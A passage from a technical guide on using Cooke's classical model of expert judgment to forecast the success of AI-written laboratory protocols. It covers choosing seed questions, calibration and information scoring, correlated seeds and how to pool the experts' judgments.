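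| Next month a robot will follow an AI-written plan for a Bradford assay, a dye test for protein concentration, on 20 samples. How many results will be within 10% of the known concentration? | Nearby field, future result |
| Last year 20 students each made a buffer from the same written instructions. How many buffers were within 0.05 pH units of the intended value? | Nearby field, past result |

The buffer question is the weakest of the four because it concerns only one step, whereas the answers to the others depend on both the quality of a recipe and the skill of whoever carries it out. Seeds should also differ from one another. If the same technician runs every experiment in the same week, one faulty incubator could spoil them all. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) shows that seeds with a shared cause are equivalent to a smaller number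 of independent seeds.

The analyst's choice of seed questions can also introduce bias. An analyst looking through a laboratory notebook tends to pick the surprising results, and questions based only on those make every expert look overconfident. It is safer to decide which experiments qualify before looking at their results, and then choose among them at random.

Finally, the people who will use the result have to accept the seeds as a fair test. Colson and Cooke warn that reviewers will reject the weights if they don't believe performance on the seeds indicates skill on the target. An evaluator can reduce this risk by showing the questions to the developer and to outside critics before anyone knows how the experts did.

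### How many seeds

Ten seed questions is the usual minimum. Cooke originally advised eight to ten, and most of the 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 had ten. The 49 studies average about twelve. Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15, provided there are no more than 35 target questions and the workshop lasts at least a day, though they say this advice is based on experience rather than research into fatigue. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites the decision analyst Robert Clemen's view that the method probably needs more than ten, and weighs this against the time experts need to answer each extra question.

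A simple calculation shows how extra seed questions help detect overconfidence. Suppose an overconfident expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. The analyst flags anyone with too many misses, setting the limit so that a perfectly calibrated expert has only about a 1% chance of being flagged.

| Number of seeds | Misses needed for a flag | Chance of flagging a calibrated expert | Chance of flagging the overconfident expert |
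|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 32% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.3% | 62% |
| 15 | 5 | 1.3% | 78% |
| 20 | 6 | 1.1% | 87% |

With five seeds, the overconfident expert would usually go undetected. Increasing the number from 10 to 15 helps considerably, but going on to 20 helps less. The classical model uses a finer score than a count of misses, but that score is also limited by the small number of seeds. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) also found diminishing returns, using language models in place of human experts. Performance weights gave 85.85% accuracy on exam questions with five seeds per subject and 87.42% with fifty.

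### Where seeds for AI-written protocols could come from

Scientific papers are the most convenient source of past results, but they are biased because laboratories mostly publish what worked. Suppose a laboratory tries ten recipes, gets crystals from three and publishes only those three. An expert who thinks nearly every recipe works will look well calibrated on the published ones, while one who correctly expects three in ten to work will look far too pessimistic. Performance weighting would then give more weight to the first expert, whose judgement is worse.

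Published effects are also often too large. If someone tests 44 variants of a protocol once each, and none is better than the original, 30% measurement noise will still make the highest-scoring one look about two-thirds better. A second test would usually show a much smaller effect.

Unpublished notebooks avoid much of this problem if they include the failures. Many such records exist. Benchling, whose software many biologists use for their notes, has built two benchmarks from contributors' notebooks and modified protocols. An evaluator would need the outcomes as well as the plans, and might have to sign a confidentiality agreement to get them. Notebooks can also be incomplete, because scientists often write "didn't work" without measuring anything and may have changed the recipe halfway through. Most of the protocols were written by people, so they test whether an expert can judge a recipe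 but not whether she can judge a model's typical mistakes.

Automated platforms routinely record failures and can repeat an experiment many times under the same conditions. For example, *BioProVLA-Agent* (2026) describes a laboratory robot that attempted each of its longer tasks 20 times. The analyst needs the number of complete runs, but the paper's main measure is the share of steps completed. A robot that finished four of five steps in every attempt would score 80% without ever completing the task.

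Results from one site may not hold at another. *WetRobo* (2026) compared two ways of controlling a robot arm to handle a bottle cap. A model trained on demonstrations in one laboratory succeeded there but failed in a second, while a coding agent that adapted its program to each laboratory succeeded in both. Seed questions should therefore name the site, and some should come from the site where the target protocol would run.

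### AI-written protocols that laboratories have already run

The closest match to the target would be other protocols that a model wrote and someone carried out. A few groups have published such runs on harmless material.

For *ABC-Bench*, Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's model o4-mini-high the instructions for a commercial DNA-assembly kit, photographs of a pipetting robot's deck and a list of what was in each well. The model had to calculate the volumes and write the robot's script. When the script would not load, a human assistant passed the error message back, and the model corrected it, usually at once. The assistant changed nothing else. Sequencing confirmed that all three experiments produced the intended DNA. Three successes are encouraging, but a method that works only half the time would produce them one time in eight. The kit's manufacturer had already designed the chemistry, so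 the runs mainly tested whether the model could turn good instructions into working code.

OpenAI and Red Queen Bio gave GPT-5 more freedom. The model proposed 44 variants of a DNA-assembly reaction over five rounds, seeing the best results of each round before the next. It also proposed 13 ways of getting the DNA into bacteria. Scientists tested each variant once. In three repeats of each, the best assembly reaction was 2.6 times as efficient as the standard one, the best way of getting DNA into bacteria was 36 times as efficient, and the two together were 79 times as efficient. But when the scientists retested the eight leading assembly reactions, many had smaller effects than before, as one would expect after picking the highest of 44 single measurements.

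The complete set of 57 results would be much more useful for seed questions than the winners alone. An analyst could ask how many of the 44 reactions beat the standard one, or how much a randomly chosen variant improved on it. OpenAI would have to supply the ordinary and disappointing results, because its published chart shows only the best assembly reaction so far after each round.

ProtoPilot has the widest range of outcomes:

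| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Growing bacteria in 96 wells | 96 of 96 grew |
| Copying a marker piece of DNA from 24 bacterial clones | 24 of 24 worked |
| Building two plasmids (small DNA rings) | Both built |
| Making 16 single-mutation variants | 15 of 16 confirmed |
| Assembling four longer pieces of DNA | 4 of 4, after repairs |

Almost everything worked, which makes these results less informative as seeds, because an expert who always predicts success would do well. Questions about the details would be better. For the four longer pieces, "4 of 4" means that at least one clone of each had the correct sequence. Of the 48 clones that Jiang and colleagues sequenced, 29 were correct. Whether a question allows repairs matters even more, because none of the four plates gave usable colonies in the first attempt to grow the clones. The answer would be four with repairs allowed and zero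 without them. All four plates failed together, so they would hardly count as four separate seeds.

In a smaller demonstration, described in *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026), GPT-5 turned a written Bradford assay protocol into structured steps and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. A rule-based program then translated the steps into robot commands, and the assay ran from start to finish on the first attempt. A single success selected for publication has the same bias as other published results. Experts may also have read about these projects, so the published numbers are better suited to training than to scoring.

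### A grade is not a result

Benchmarks offer hundreds of scored AI-written protocols, but most are unsuitable as seed questions because their scores are someone's judgment of the text rather than a laboratory result.

*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) recovered 149 tasks from changes that scientists had made to published protocols. A model answered the scientist's question about each change, and another model graded the answer against a weighted list of criteria, giving no, partial or full credit for each. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 59.2% of the available credit. This score is not the share of its protocols that would work, because an answer could satisfy nine criteria out of ten but omit a step without which the experiment fails, or lose credit for poor explanation and still work.

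If such grades served as seeds, the experts would be predicting a grader's opinion, and if the grader shared their mistakes, they would score well for making them. Human graders do not solve this, because they disagree with one another. Three laboratory scientists who ranked protocols from seven AI systems for Jiang and colleagues reached an agreement of 0.495 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The automatic grades closely matched the scientists' combined preferences, but that does not show whether the protocols work.

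A simulator is more objective. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) asked models for complete plans to build 50 DNA constructs taken from laboratory notebooks, and ran the plans in software that tracks what each reaction would produce. A plan passed if it ended with only the right product. Pass rates ranged from 4.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 27.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Failed plans usually looked complete and well reasoned, and many failed because of errors such as using two primers that cannot work in the same reaction. This is a good reason to put a careful designer on the panel, and a further reason to distrust grades for plausibility.

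Even so, software cannot reproduce every difference in reagents and handling, and the study does not measure success at the bench. The error can go in either direction. A plan that passes in simulation may fail at the bench because of old reagents, while o4-mini-high did better with the real robot than in simulation, probably because it did not always check its script in the simulator. An analyst could use simulator results as nearby-field seeds, for example by asking how many of ten plans for a given construct would pass. These results take few resources to produce, and nobody can know them in advance. But they should make up a minority of the seeds, because they test whether experts can find faults in a design, not whether they understand what happens at the bench.

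### Models change faster than the seeds

An expert who did well on protocols from an older model may have learned to expect mistakes that newer models no longer make. On the simulated version of *ABC-Bench*'s robot task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had perfect scores in all ten runs. An expert who still expected wrong volumes and missing equipment would be too pessimistic about these models. A newer model's mistakes may also be harder to see, which could make another expert too optimistic.

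A model's performance can vary considerably with how it is used. In the cloning study by Sivakumar and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra passed 16.8% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 27.0% at its highest. Given ten attempts at each task, it solved 72% of the tasks at least once. If the target protocol is the best of ten drafts, seed questions based on single drafts will understate the model's performance, provided that whoever chose the draft could tell which one was good.

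The best remedy is to commission new runs of harmless protocols that the model under evaluation wrote with the same settings, tools and number of drafts as the target protocol. If the experts will know which model wrote the target protocol, they should also know which model wrote each seed protocol. Fifteen seeds with 20 runs each would require 300 runs, which may be feasible for small crystallization drops but not for an experiment that takes a month.

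An evaluator with less money could run five new protocols and take the other ten seeds from notebooks and earlier models. Comparing how the experts' ranges perform on the two groups would give some indication of whether the older seeds are still a fair test, although five new results would be enough to detect only a large difference. If the experts do much worse on the new protocols, the evaluator should not rely on weights that come mainly from the older seeds.

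## Scoring each expert's calibration and informativeness

When the seed experiments are finished, the analyst can calculate each expert's calibration and information scores.

### The calibration score

An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers to a question into four bins, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The analyst counts how many realizations fell in each bin and divides each count by the number of seeds to get the observed shares.

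Suppose a crystallographer has answered ten seed questions. Two realizations fell below her 5th percentile, three in each of the middle bins, and two above her 95th, so the observed shares are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. For each bin, the analyst multiplies the observed share s by the natural logarithm of s divided by the stated probability, then adds up the four results. This sum, the relative information, is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly and grows as they diverge. Multiplying it by twice the number of seeds, N, gives the test statistic:

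> T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

An empty bin adds zero to the sum. For the crystallographer, each outer bin adds 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) = 0.277 and each middle bin adds 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) = −0.122. The sum is 0.311, so T is 20 × 0.311 = 6.22.

The analyst then calculates the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. With many independent seeds, such an expert's T would follow a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, because the fourth share is fixed once the other three are known. The probability of a T of 6.22 or more is 0.10, and this p-value is the crystallographer's calibration score.

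| Realizations in the four bins | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.01 | 0.002 |
| 0, 0, 10, 0 | 15.97 | 0.001 |

All ten realizations were above the last expert's medians, which happens to a calibrated expert about once in a thousand panels. Counting misses would not reveal this, because her ranges contained every realization. The calibration score detects experts who are consistently too pessimistic or too optimistic, as well as those whose ranges are too narrow.

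The calibration score needs many more seed questions to detect ranges that are too wide than ranges that are too narrow. An expert whose ranges always contain the true value, and whose medians are too high as often as too low, scores 0.55 with 10 seed questions, 0.24 with 20 and 0.10 with 30. This matters less in practice because experts are seldom underconfident.

### Reading a score from ten seeds

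The chi-square distribution is only a rough approximation with ten seeds. A common rule of thumb is to have at least five expected results in every bin, though practitioners often accept one. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, notes that ten seeds give only half an expected result in each outer bin. He concludes that ten seeds are enough to detect gross differences between experts but not fine ones, and defends ten as a compromise because most panels contain gross differences. The approximation is slightly lenient. In simulations that Yuri Calleo ran for *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, 2.9% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 on ten independent seeds, when 5% should have. An analyst can avoid the approximation by simulating thousands of sets of ten results with the right probabilities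 and counting how often T is at least as large as the expert's.

Differences between high scores mean little. The best possible score with ten seeds is 0.83, because half a realization can't fall in a bin, and a score of 1 needs at least 20 seeds. Hanea and Nane compare two experts who gave identical answers to ten seeds, except that four of one expert's medians were exactly right. The expert with the four exact medians scored 0.39, and the other scored 0.83. The model puts a realization equal to the median in the bin below it, so the exact medians changed the counts from 1, 4, 4, 1 to 1, 6, 2, 1. Hanea and Nane therefore regard any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good and warn against ranking experts who are all above it. But an expert's weight in the model depends on the exact score, so if these two had equal information scores, the one with the four exact medians would get less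 than half the other's weight.

Ties like these will be common if the seed questions are about how many of 20 runs succeed. If each run has an even chance of success, exactly ten succeed 18% of the time. An expert who knows this and answers 6, 10 and 14 has a 53% chance of a result in her second bin and a 39% chance of one in her third, instead of 45% each. The analyst can prevent ties by asking for percentiles halfway between whole numbers, such as 9.5 or 10.5.

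The analyst also cannot directly compare scores from panels with different numbers of seeds. On 10 seeds, the counts 3, 2, 2, 3 score 0.002. The same shares on 20 seeds, 6, 4, 4, 6, score about one in 700,000, because there is twice as much evidence of the same miscalibration. To make the scores comparable, the analyst keeps the larger panel's observed shares but uses N = 10 in the formula. The Excalibur software offers this adjustment as "calibration power".

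### The information score

To measure how concentrated an expert's probabilities are, the classical model compares them with a flat distribution over a background range. For each question, the analyst finds the lowest and highest values among all the experts' percentiles and, for a seed, the realization. The background range extends this interval by 10% of its width at each end, which is the "overshoot". If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the background range that the expert's four bins cover, her information score for the question is:

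> I = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

Suppose a seed question asks for the length of the largest crystal in a drop. A technician answers 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 millimetres, a professor answers 0.05, 0.15 and 0.35, and the true length is 0.18. The values run from 0.05 to 0.35, so the background range is 0.02 to 0.38. The technician's bins cover 22%, 14%, 14% and 50% of that range, and her informativeness score is −0.07 + 0.53 + 0.53 − 0.12 = 0.87. The professor's percentiles span almost the whole range, so his score is only 0.07. The true length has almost no effect on these scores. The analyst averages each expert's scores over all the seed questions.

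An expert's information score also depends on the rest of the panel. If a third expert answers 0.05, 0.30 and 1.00, the background range becomes much wider. Its lower end would fall below zero, so the analyst has to cut it off at zero separately, because Excalibur cannot set such limits. The technician's score rises to 1.89 and the professor's to 1.00, though neither has changed an answer, and the ratio between their scores falls from twelve to less than two. Information scores are therefore not comparable between studies.

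An expert who gives a wide range can still get a high informativeness score. On a scale from 0 to 100, the answers 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, and so do 15, 17 and 75. The second set scores as high, despite a 90% range three times as wide, because it puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. When the answers to a question span more than about four orders of magnitude, Hanea and Nane advise using a background that is flat on a logarithmic scale. Otherwise, the difference between one and a thousand would count as negligible next to a million.

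Halving the distance between an expert's percentiles adds about 0.6 to the information score. That roughly doubles a score of 0.6 but raises a score of 1.5 by only about 40%, so the rule of thumb in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, that half the range means twice the score, is accurate only for scores near 0.6.

Calibration dominates the product of the two scores because it can differ by a factor of thousands between experts on the same panel, whereas their information scores usually differ by less than a factor of three. For example, an expert with counts 3, 2, 2, 3 and an information score of 1.15 has a product of 0.002. Another with counts 1, 4, 4, 1 and an information score of 0.55 has a product of 0.46, more than 200 times as high.

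### Does the score reward honest answers?

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can expect the best score by stating what she believes, and strictly proper if any other answer has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, explain that such rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest. Many plausible rules are not proper. Suppose an evaluator pays experts in proportion to the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. An expert who believes a recipe has a 70% chance of working would expect 70% of the maximum payment if she claimed to be certain of success, but only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) if she stated her true belief.

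Clemen (2008) asked in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* whether the classical model gives experts an incentive to report their beliefs honestly for each variable. The calibration score does not provide this incentive because it depends only on the total number of realizations in each bin, so an expert can score well by making errors that balance out.

A cynic who knows nothing about crystals could score well on ten seed questions that ask for percentages. For four of them, he gives 1, 98 and 99 as his 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so the truth almost certainly falls between his 5th and 50th. For another four he gives 1, 2 and 99, so it almost certainly falls between his 50th and 95th. He gives 97, 98 and 99 for the ninth, where the truth is probably below his range, and 1, 2 and 3 for the tenth, where it is probably above. Unless a true value is extreme, his counts are 1, 4, 4, 1 and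 his calibration score is 0.83. Because every answer puts at least two percentiles close together, his average information score is 1.89, measured relative to a uniform distribution from 0 to 100. An honest expert with the same counts and ranges like 40, 50 and 60 would have an information score of 1.15, so the cynic would get about 65% more weight.

Cooke responds that the calibration score is proper for long-run frequencies. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, proves that as the number of seeds grows, an expert comes to expect the best score only if she believes the bin frequencies are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The proof also covers the product of the calibration and informativeness scores, provided that experts below some cut-off get no weight, but it does not establish where the cut-off should be. It assumes that the expert considers the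 seeds independent and gives the same bin probabilities to all of them, so it does not apply to the cynic, who does not meet this assumption.

The result is also weaker for ten seeds than for many. An honest, perfectly calibrated expert can expect a calibration score of about 0.44 on ten seeds. If she widened every range until no true value fell outside it, she could still expect about 0.41. The main reason not to do so is that her information score would fall.

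Cooke also argues that rewarding honesty and rewarding quality are different aims. *Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy* (Cooke, 2022) gives the example of an expert who assigns each of 100 coin tosses a 50% chance of heads. A rule that scores one toss at a time gives her the same score for heads as for tails, so her total is the same for 100 heads as for 50 heads and 50 tails. The calibration approach evaluates all the tosses together, so it would show that 100 heads contradict her forecast.

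The coin example shows only that we cannot tell from her total alone that she was wrong. If a colleague had given heads a 90% chance each time, proper scoring would still have correctly ranked him far above her after 100 heads.

Another example compares two weather forecasters who each make 1,000 forecasts of the chance of rain, 100 each at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. It rains exactly as often as the first forecaster predicts. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days with a forecast below 50% and on 99% of the days with a forecast above 50%. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) calculate Brier scores of 0.34 for the first forecaster and 0.18 for the second. Lower is better on this common proper score, so the badly calibrated forecaster scores better. In his *Supplementary Information*, Cooke writes "woe unto anyone" who bases decisions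 on that forecaster's predictions.

For many decisions, though, the second forecaster is the better choice. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% would be right on 99% of days with him and 75% with her. Any other threshold would work at least as well with him, because he separates wet days from dry ones almost perfectly. Relying on him is dangerous when a decision depends on the exact probability, since it rains on only 1% of the days he gives a 45% chance. An evaluator who puts a panel's probability into a risk calculation needs that probability to be right, which is a good reason to insist on calibration but not to ignore proper scores, which would have exposed the cynic.

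One such score is the quantile score, which Calleo uses to compare forecasts. For the 5th percentile, the penalty is 0.05 times the distance between the answer and the truth if the truth is higher, and 0.95 times that distance if the truth is lower. The weights are reversed for the 95th percentile, and both are 0.5 for the median. If the truth is 50, the honest answers of 40, 50 and 60 receive a total penalty of 1, while the cynic's answers of 1, 98 and 99 receive 28.9.

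The quantile score's usual drawback is that its penalties have units, so an analyst cannot sensibly add one in millimetres to one in degrees. Nane and Cooke raise this objection to a related score and devise a version without units, based on where each realization falls in the expert's own distribution. Their version has an exact p-value and needs no chi-square approximation, but it cannot distinguish an expert whose realizations always fall at her 40th percentile from one whose realizations fall equally often at the 40th and the 60th. An AI-written protocol can avoid the problem of units more simply. If every seed question is about the number of successes in 20 runs, all the penalties have the same unit, and the analyst can report the average quantile score next to the classical one. An expert who is near the top on one score and near the bottom on the other deserves a closer look.

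### Yes-or-no forecasts

The usual score for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. (Nane and Cooke's figures for the weather forecasters use double this scale.) The score is strictly proper, which means an expert minimizes her expected penalty only by reporting what she believes. An expert who believes a recipe has a 70% chance of working expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if she reports 70%, and 0.25 if she reports 90%.

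Suppose an expert gives each of ten recipes a 0.9 chance of working, and seven work. Her Brier score is 0.25, the same as if she had said 0.5 every time. The score is the sum of two parts. The calibration part is the squared gap between her forecast and the observed frequency, (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. The other part, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, measures how mixed the outcomes were among recipes she gave the same probability. She could have reduced it only by telling good recipes from bad ones.

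She looks overconfident, but the result could be due to luck. If each recipe had a 0.9 chance of working, seven or fewer of the ten would work 7% of the time, so the analyst cannot reject her forecasts at the usual 5% level. If 14 of 20 recipes had worked, the success rate would be the same, but the p-value would be 0.01 and the analyst could reject them.

Yes-or-no forecasts are harder to check in practice because their probabilities vary from question to question. Every percentile question tests the same four probabilities, so all ten results from ten questions count toward a single test. But if 20 yes-or-no forecasts are spread evenly over 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, there are only four forecasts at each value. This is one reason calibration scoring needs many more seed questions when they are yes-or-no.

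Comparing experts takes many results too. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, discusses how to tell luck from skill in prediction tournaments, and elicitation faces the same problem. Suppose each recipe has a 0.9 chance of working, and one expert always says 0.9 while another always says 0.7. The second expert will do at least as well as the first on the Brier score 26% of the time with ten recipes, 13% with 20 and 4% with 40.

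An evaluator cannot get more seed questions by treating 20 runs of one recipe as 20 yes-or-no questions, because a flaw in the recipe would affect every run. When a single assessment has several outcomes, *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* therefore counts the assessment once instead of counting each outcome.

### Seeds that share a cause

Experiments with separate recipes can also fail together if they share a material. Suppose ten seed experiments use two bottles of buffer, five experiments each, and one bottle is faulty. All five experiments with the faulty bottle produce fewer crystals than any expert thought likely. An expert whose other five answers were good ends up with counts of 5, 2, 3, 0 and a calibration score of 0.0006. Her score is this low because the chi-square calculation treats the five misses as independent, although they all came from one faulty bottle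 that she did not foresee.

Calleo studied this problem by simulating perfectly calibrated experts who answered seed questions whose outcomes shared a cause. A correct test at the 5% level would reject 5% of these experts. The classical score rejected up to 14% with ten seeds, and 68% with 100 strongly related seeds. Adding seeds made the problem worse because the test treated each one as independent evidence, although most of them reflected the same surprise in the shared cause. Experts who knew less about the individual seeds were affected most, because that surprise made up more of their error.

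To make the correction, analysts divide T by a "design effect" before looking up the p-value. The design effect is 1 for independent seeds and grows as the seeds become more closely related. Dividing the number of seeds by the design effect gives the effective number, which is how many independent seeds would carry the same information. Analysts can apply this basic correction in Excalibur by setting the calibration power to one divided by the design effect. Hanea and Nane advise using that setting only to compare studies with different numbers of seeds, but Calleo's work adds a second use.

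The following table applies Calleo's formula for clustered seeds to 15 experiments. The correlation describes how strongly a surprise in one experiment is associated with a surprise in another that used the same batch of reagents.

| How the 15 seeds share reagents | Effective number, correlation 0.25 | Effective number, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 separate batches | 15 | 15 |
| 5 batches of 3 | 13 | 11 |
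| 3 batches of 5 | 11 | 8 |
| 1 batch of 15 | 7 | 4 |

An evaluator who runs all 15 seed experiments with one batch of reagents may learn only as much about the experts as from four independent experiments, and further experiments with the same batch would hardly help. The same applies to 15 experiments from one laboratory if its water, incubator or technician affects them all. Preparing five batches, or splitting the work between two laboratories, is cheaper than adding more seed experiments.

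For the expert with the faulty bottle, a correlation of 0.5 within each batch gives a design effect of 1.85. This lowers her T from 17.3 to 9.4 and raises her score from 0.0006 to 0.02. The new score is still poor, but it is about forty times as high, and her weight depends on the score. A stronger correlation would raise it further.

The problem also affects published studies. Calleo re-examined three panels, on political violence, terrorism and conflict, and oil and economic growth, whose seed questions covered similar quantities in different regions and periods. In the main estimates, 21 seeds carried about as much information as 11 independent ones, 18 as much as 13, and 20 as much as 11. All three panels still looked poorly calibrated overall, but the conclusions about some experts changed. One terrorism expert's score rose from 0.015 to 0.079, above the usual threshold, though other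 reasonable assumptions about which seeds were related gave scores from 0.017 to 0.145.

Correcting the scores for related seeds means counting them as fewer effective seeds, which makes poorly calibrated experts harder to detect. In simulations with 30 seeds, an expert whose ranges were 65% of the correct width scored below 0.05 in 65% of cases when the seeds were independent, but in only 34% when the seeds were strongly related and the score was correctly adjusted. The correction did not improve the combined forecasts either, and sometimes made them slightly worse, because the harsher classical scores mostly penalized experts who were miscalibrated. Its main benefit is that a score of 0.02 means the same thing whether or not the seeds are related.

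The elicitation data alone cannot fully distinguish a shared surprise from a shared bias. If every result is lower than the experts expected, either something spoiled the experiments or the experts were too optimistic. Calleo suggests looking for outside evidence, such as earlier measurements of the same quantities. A laboratory can produce this evidence by including a well-tested recipe in every batch as a control. If the control fails too, the reagents probably caused the low results. The evaluator should decide beforehand whether a failed control disqualifies a batch, and should fix the correlations to use in the correction, so that nobody can choose them to favour a particular expert.

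The evaluator should correct for a shared cause only if it will not affect the target runs, as with a bad bottle or a broken incubator. Suppose one new AI model wrote all the seed recipes, and they work much better than the panel expected. Because the results share that cause, the formula would reduce the experts' penalty for underestimating them. But if the same model wrote the target protocol, the experts will probably underestimate that too, so they should receive the full penalty.

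## Combining the experts' judgments

The analyst now has a score for every expert and each expert's percentiles for the target question, but the evaluator needs one answer. The evaluator has to choose how much weight each expert gets, what to average, and whether the experts may talk to each other before they answer. All three choices should be settled before the evaluator sees the target answers, because any of them can change the result enough to change the decision.

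### Weighting the experts

Equal weighting is the simplest rule. It requires no seed questions, and nobody has to defend a ranking of the experts. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, add that every expert then feels they contribute equally. However, equal weighting gives a wildly overconfident expert as much influence as a careful one.

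Performance weights are proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores. Suppose a crystallographer scores 0.83 for calibration and 0.6 for information, a technician 0.10 and 1.5, and a professor 0.002 and 2.0. Their products are 0.50, 0.15 and 0.004, so they get 76%, 23% and 0.6% of the weight. These are global weights, which stay the same for every question. Item weights replace the average information score with the expert's score on the question at hand. A robot engineer who gives a very wide range on a chemistry question then counts for little there, but can count for more on a question about pipetting. Colson and Cooke report that analysts use item weights most often. However, an expert who carelessly gives too narrow a range on one question gains influence on that question.

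The analyst chooses the cut-off below which experts get no weight by trying every possible value, rather than simply using 0.05. For these three experts, the options are keeping all of them, dropping the professor, or keeping only the crystallographer. For each option, the analyst combines the remaining experts' seed answers, reads off the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the combined distribution, and scores them as if they came from another expert. The option with the highest product of calibration and information sets the weights for the target questions.

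Colson and Cooke's data show how the rules compare in the Great Lakes study and in an early ice-sheet study with 10 experts and 11 seed questions. Each cell gives the calibration score, the information score and their product.

| Rule | Great Lakes | Ice sheets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.04, 0.31, 0.01 | 0.49, 0.52, 0.25 |
| Global weights, no cut-off | 0.93, 0.21, 0.19 | 0.62, 0.70, 0.43 |
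| Global weights, best cut-off | 0.93, 0.21, 0.19 | 0.40, 1.55, 0.62 |
| Item weights, best cut-off | 0.93, 0.26, 0.24 | 0.62, 1.04, 0.64 |
| Best expert alone | 0.45, 0.27, 0.12 | 0.40, 1.55, 0.62 |

In the Great Lakes study, the cut-off made no difference. In the ice-sheet study, the best cut-off for global weights removed nine of the ten experts. This lowered the calibration score from 0.62 to 0.40, but the information score more than doubled, so their product rose. Even item weights gave one expert all the weight in 12 of the 33 studies. An evaluator who recruited a chemist, a technician and an engineer for their different knowledge may not want to rely on only one of them.

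The choice of cut-off can also depend on a few seed questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights of 20 experts in the 2018 ice-sheet study, using every set of 13 of its 16 seed questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one set, and for seven of them it ranged from none of the total weight to all of it. An evaluator can run the same check and should be wary of a result that changes a lot when three seed questions are left out.

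Analysts can identify the best-calibrated expert only after the panel has answered the seed questions. They then already test the option of keeping only that expert when they try the highest cut-off. A single expert can also do much worse than a group of mediocre ones. In a four-expert study that Colson and Cooke list as Nebraska, the highest-scoring expert had a calibration score of only 0.03, while the equal-weight combination scored 0.37. Performance weighting did not help because it gave that one expert all the weight.

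All these scores come from the same seed questions that set the weights, which favours performance weights. The scores don't measure how well those weights do on new questions.

### Averaging distributions or percentiles

The classical model averages the experts' probabilities into a linear pool. If one expert gives a 5% chance of fewer than four successes and another gives 60%, the equal-weight pool gives 32.5%. The analyst repeats this for every possible number of successes, and the pool's median is the value at which the averaged chance reaches 50%.

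Averaging the experts' percentiles is easier than using the linear pool, and many analysts do it without realizing that the methods differ. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. If these were days until the first crystal appears, averaging the percentiles would give a range of 5 to 6 days, which neither expert believes. The linear pool puts 45% of the probability between 0 and 1, another 45% between 10 and 11, and the rest elsewhere, so its 90% range runs from about 0 to 11.

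Percentile averaging hides disagreement. Suppose two experts expect 8 and 12 successes, each with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 2. Averaging their percentiles gives a bell curve centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 2. If they expected 4 and 16 instead, the result would be the same, whereas the standard deviation of the linear pool would rise from 2.8 to 6.3.

Colson and Cooke reproduce a short proof of why the averaged percentiles are so concentrated. The gap between an expert's neighbouring percentiles is inversely proportional to her probability density, so her percentiles lie close together where the density is high. Averaging percentiles averages these gaps, so the resulting density is the harmonic mean of the experts' densities at matching percentiles. In the 33 studies, percentile averaging failed the calibration test 18 times at the 5% level and nine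 times at the 0.1% level. The best expert failed seven times at the 5% level and never at the 0.1% level.

Averaging experts' medians also makes best guesses worse. On the *Salmonella* question, where the true number of positive samples was 200, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while the median of the equal-weight pool was close to 200. A few very high guesses pull up the average of medians but only add an upper tail to the pool. Over 570 predictions, the typical error of averaged medians was 1.46 times that of the equal-weight pool's median and 1.65 times that of the item-weighted pool's median. An evaluator who wants only a single number should therefore still ask experts for percentiles, so that their distributions can be pooled.

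Other forecasters disagree. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, notes that averaging percentiles gives the same mean as the linear pool but a narrower distribution, and cites a 2017 finding that averaging percentiles does better when the individual forecasts have large biases. *Forecasting* (2020), another review, reports that this method can also be better calibrated. The linear pool adds the experts' disagreement to the width of their individual ranges. This makes it too wide if every expert is well calibrated, but corrects for ranges that are too narrow. Most specialists on classical-model panels have been overconfident, so the linear pool is the better default for a protocol panel.

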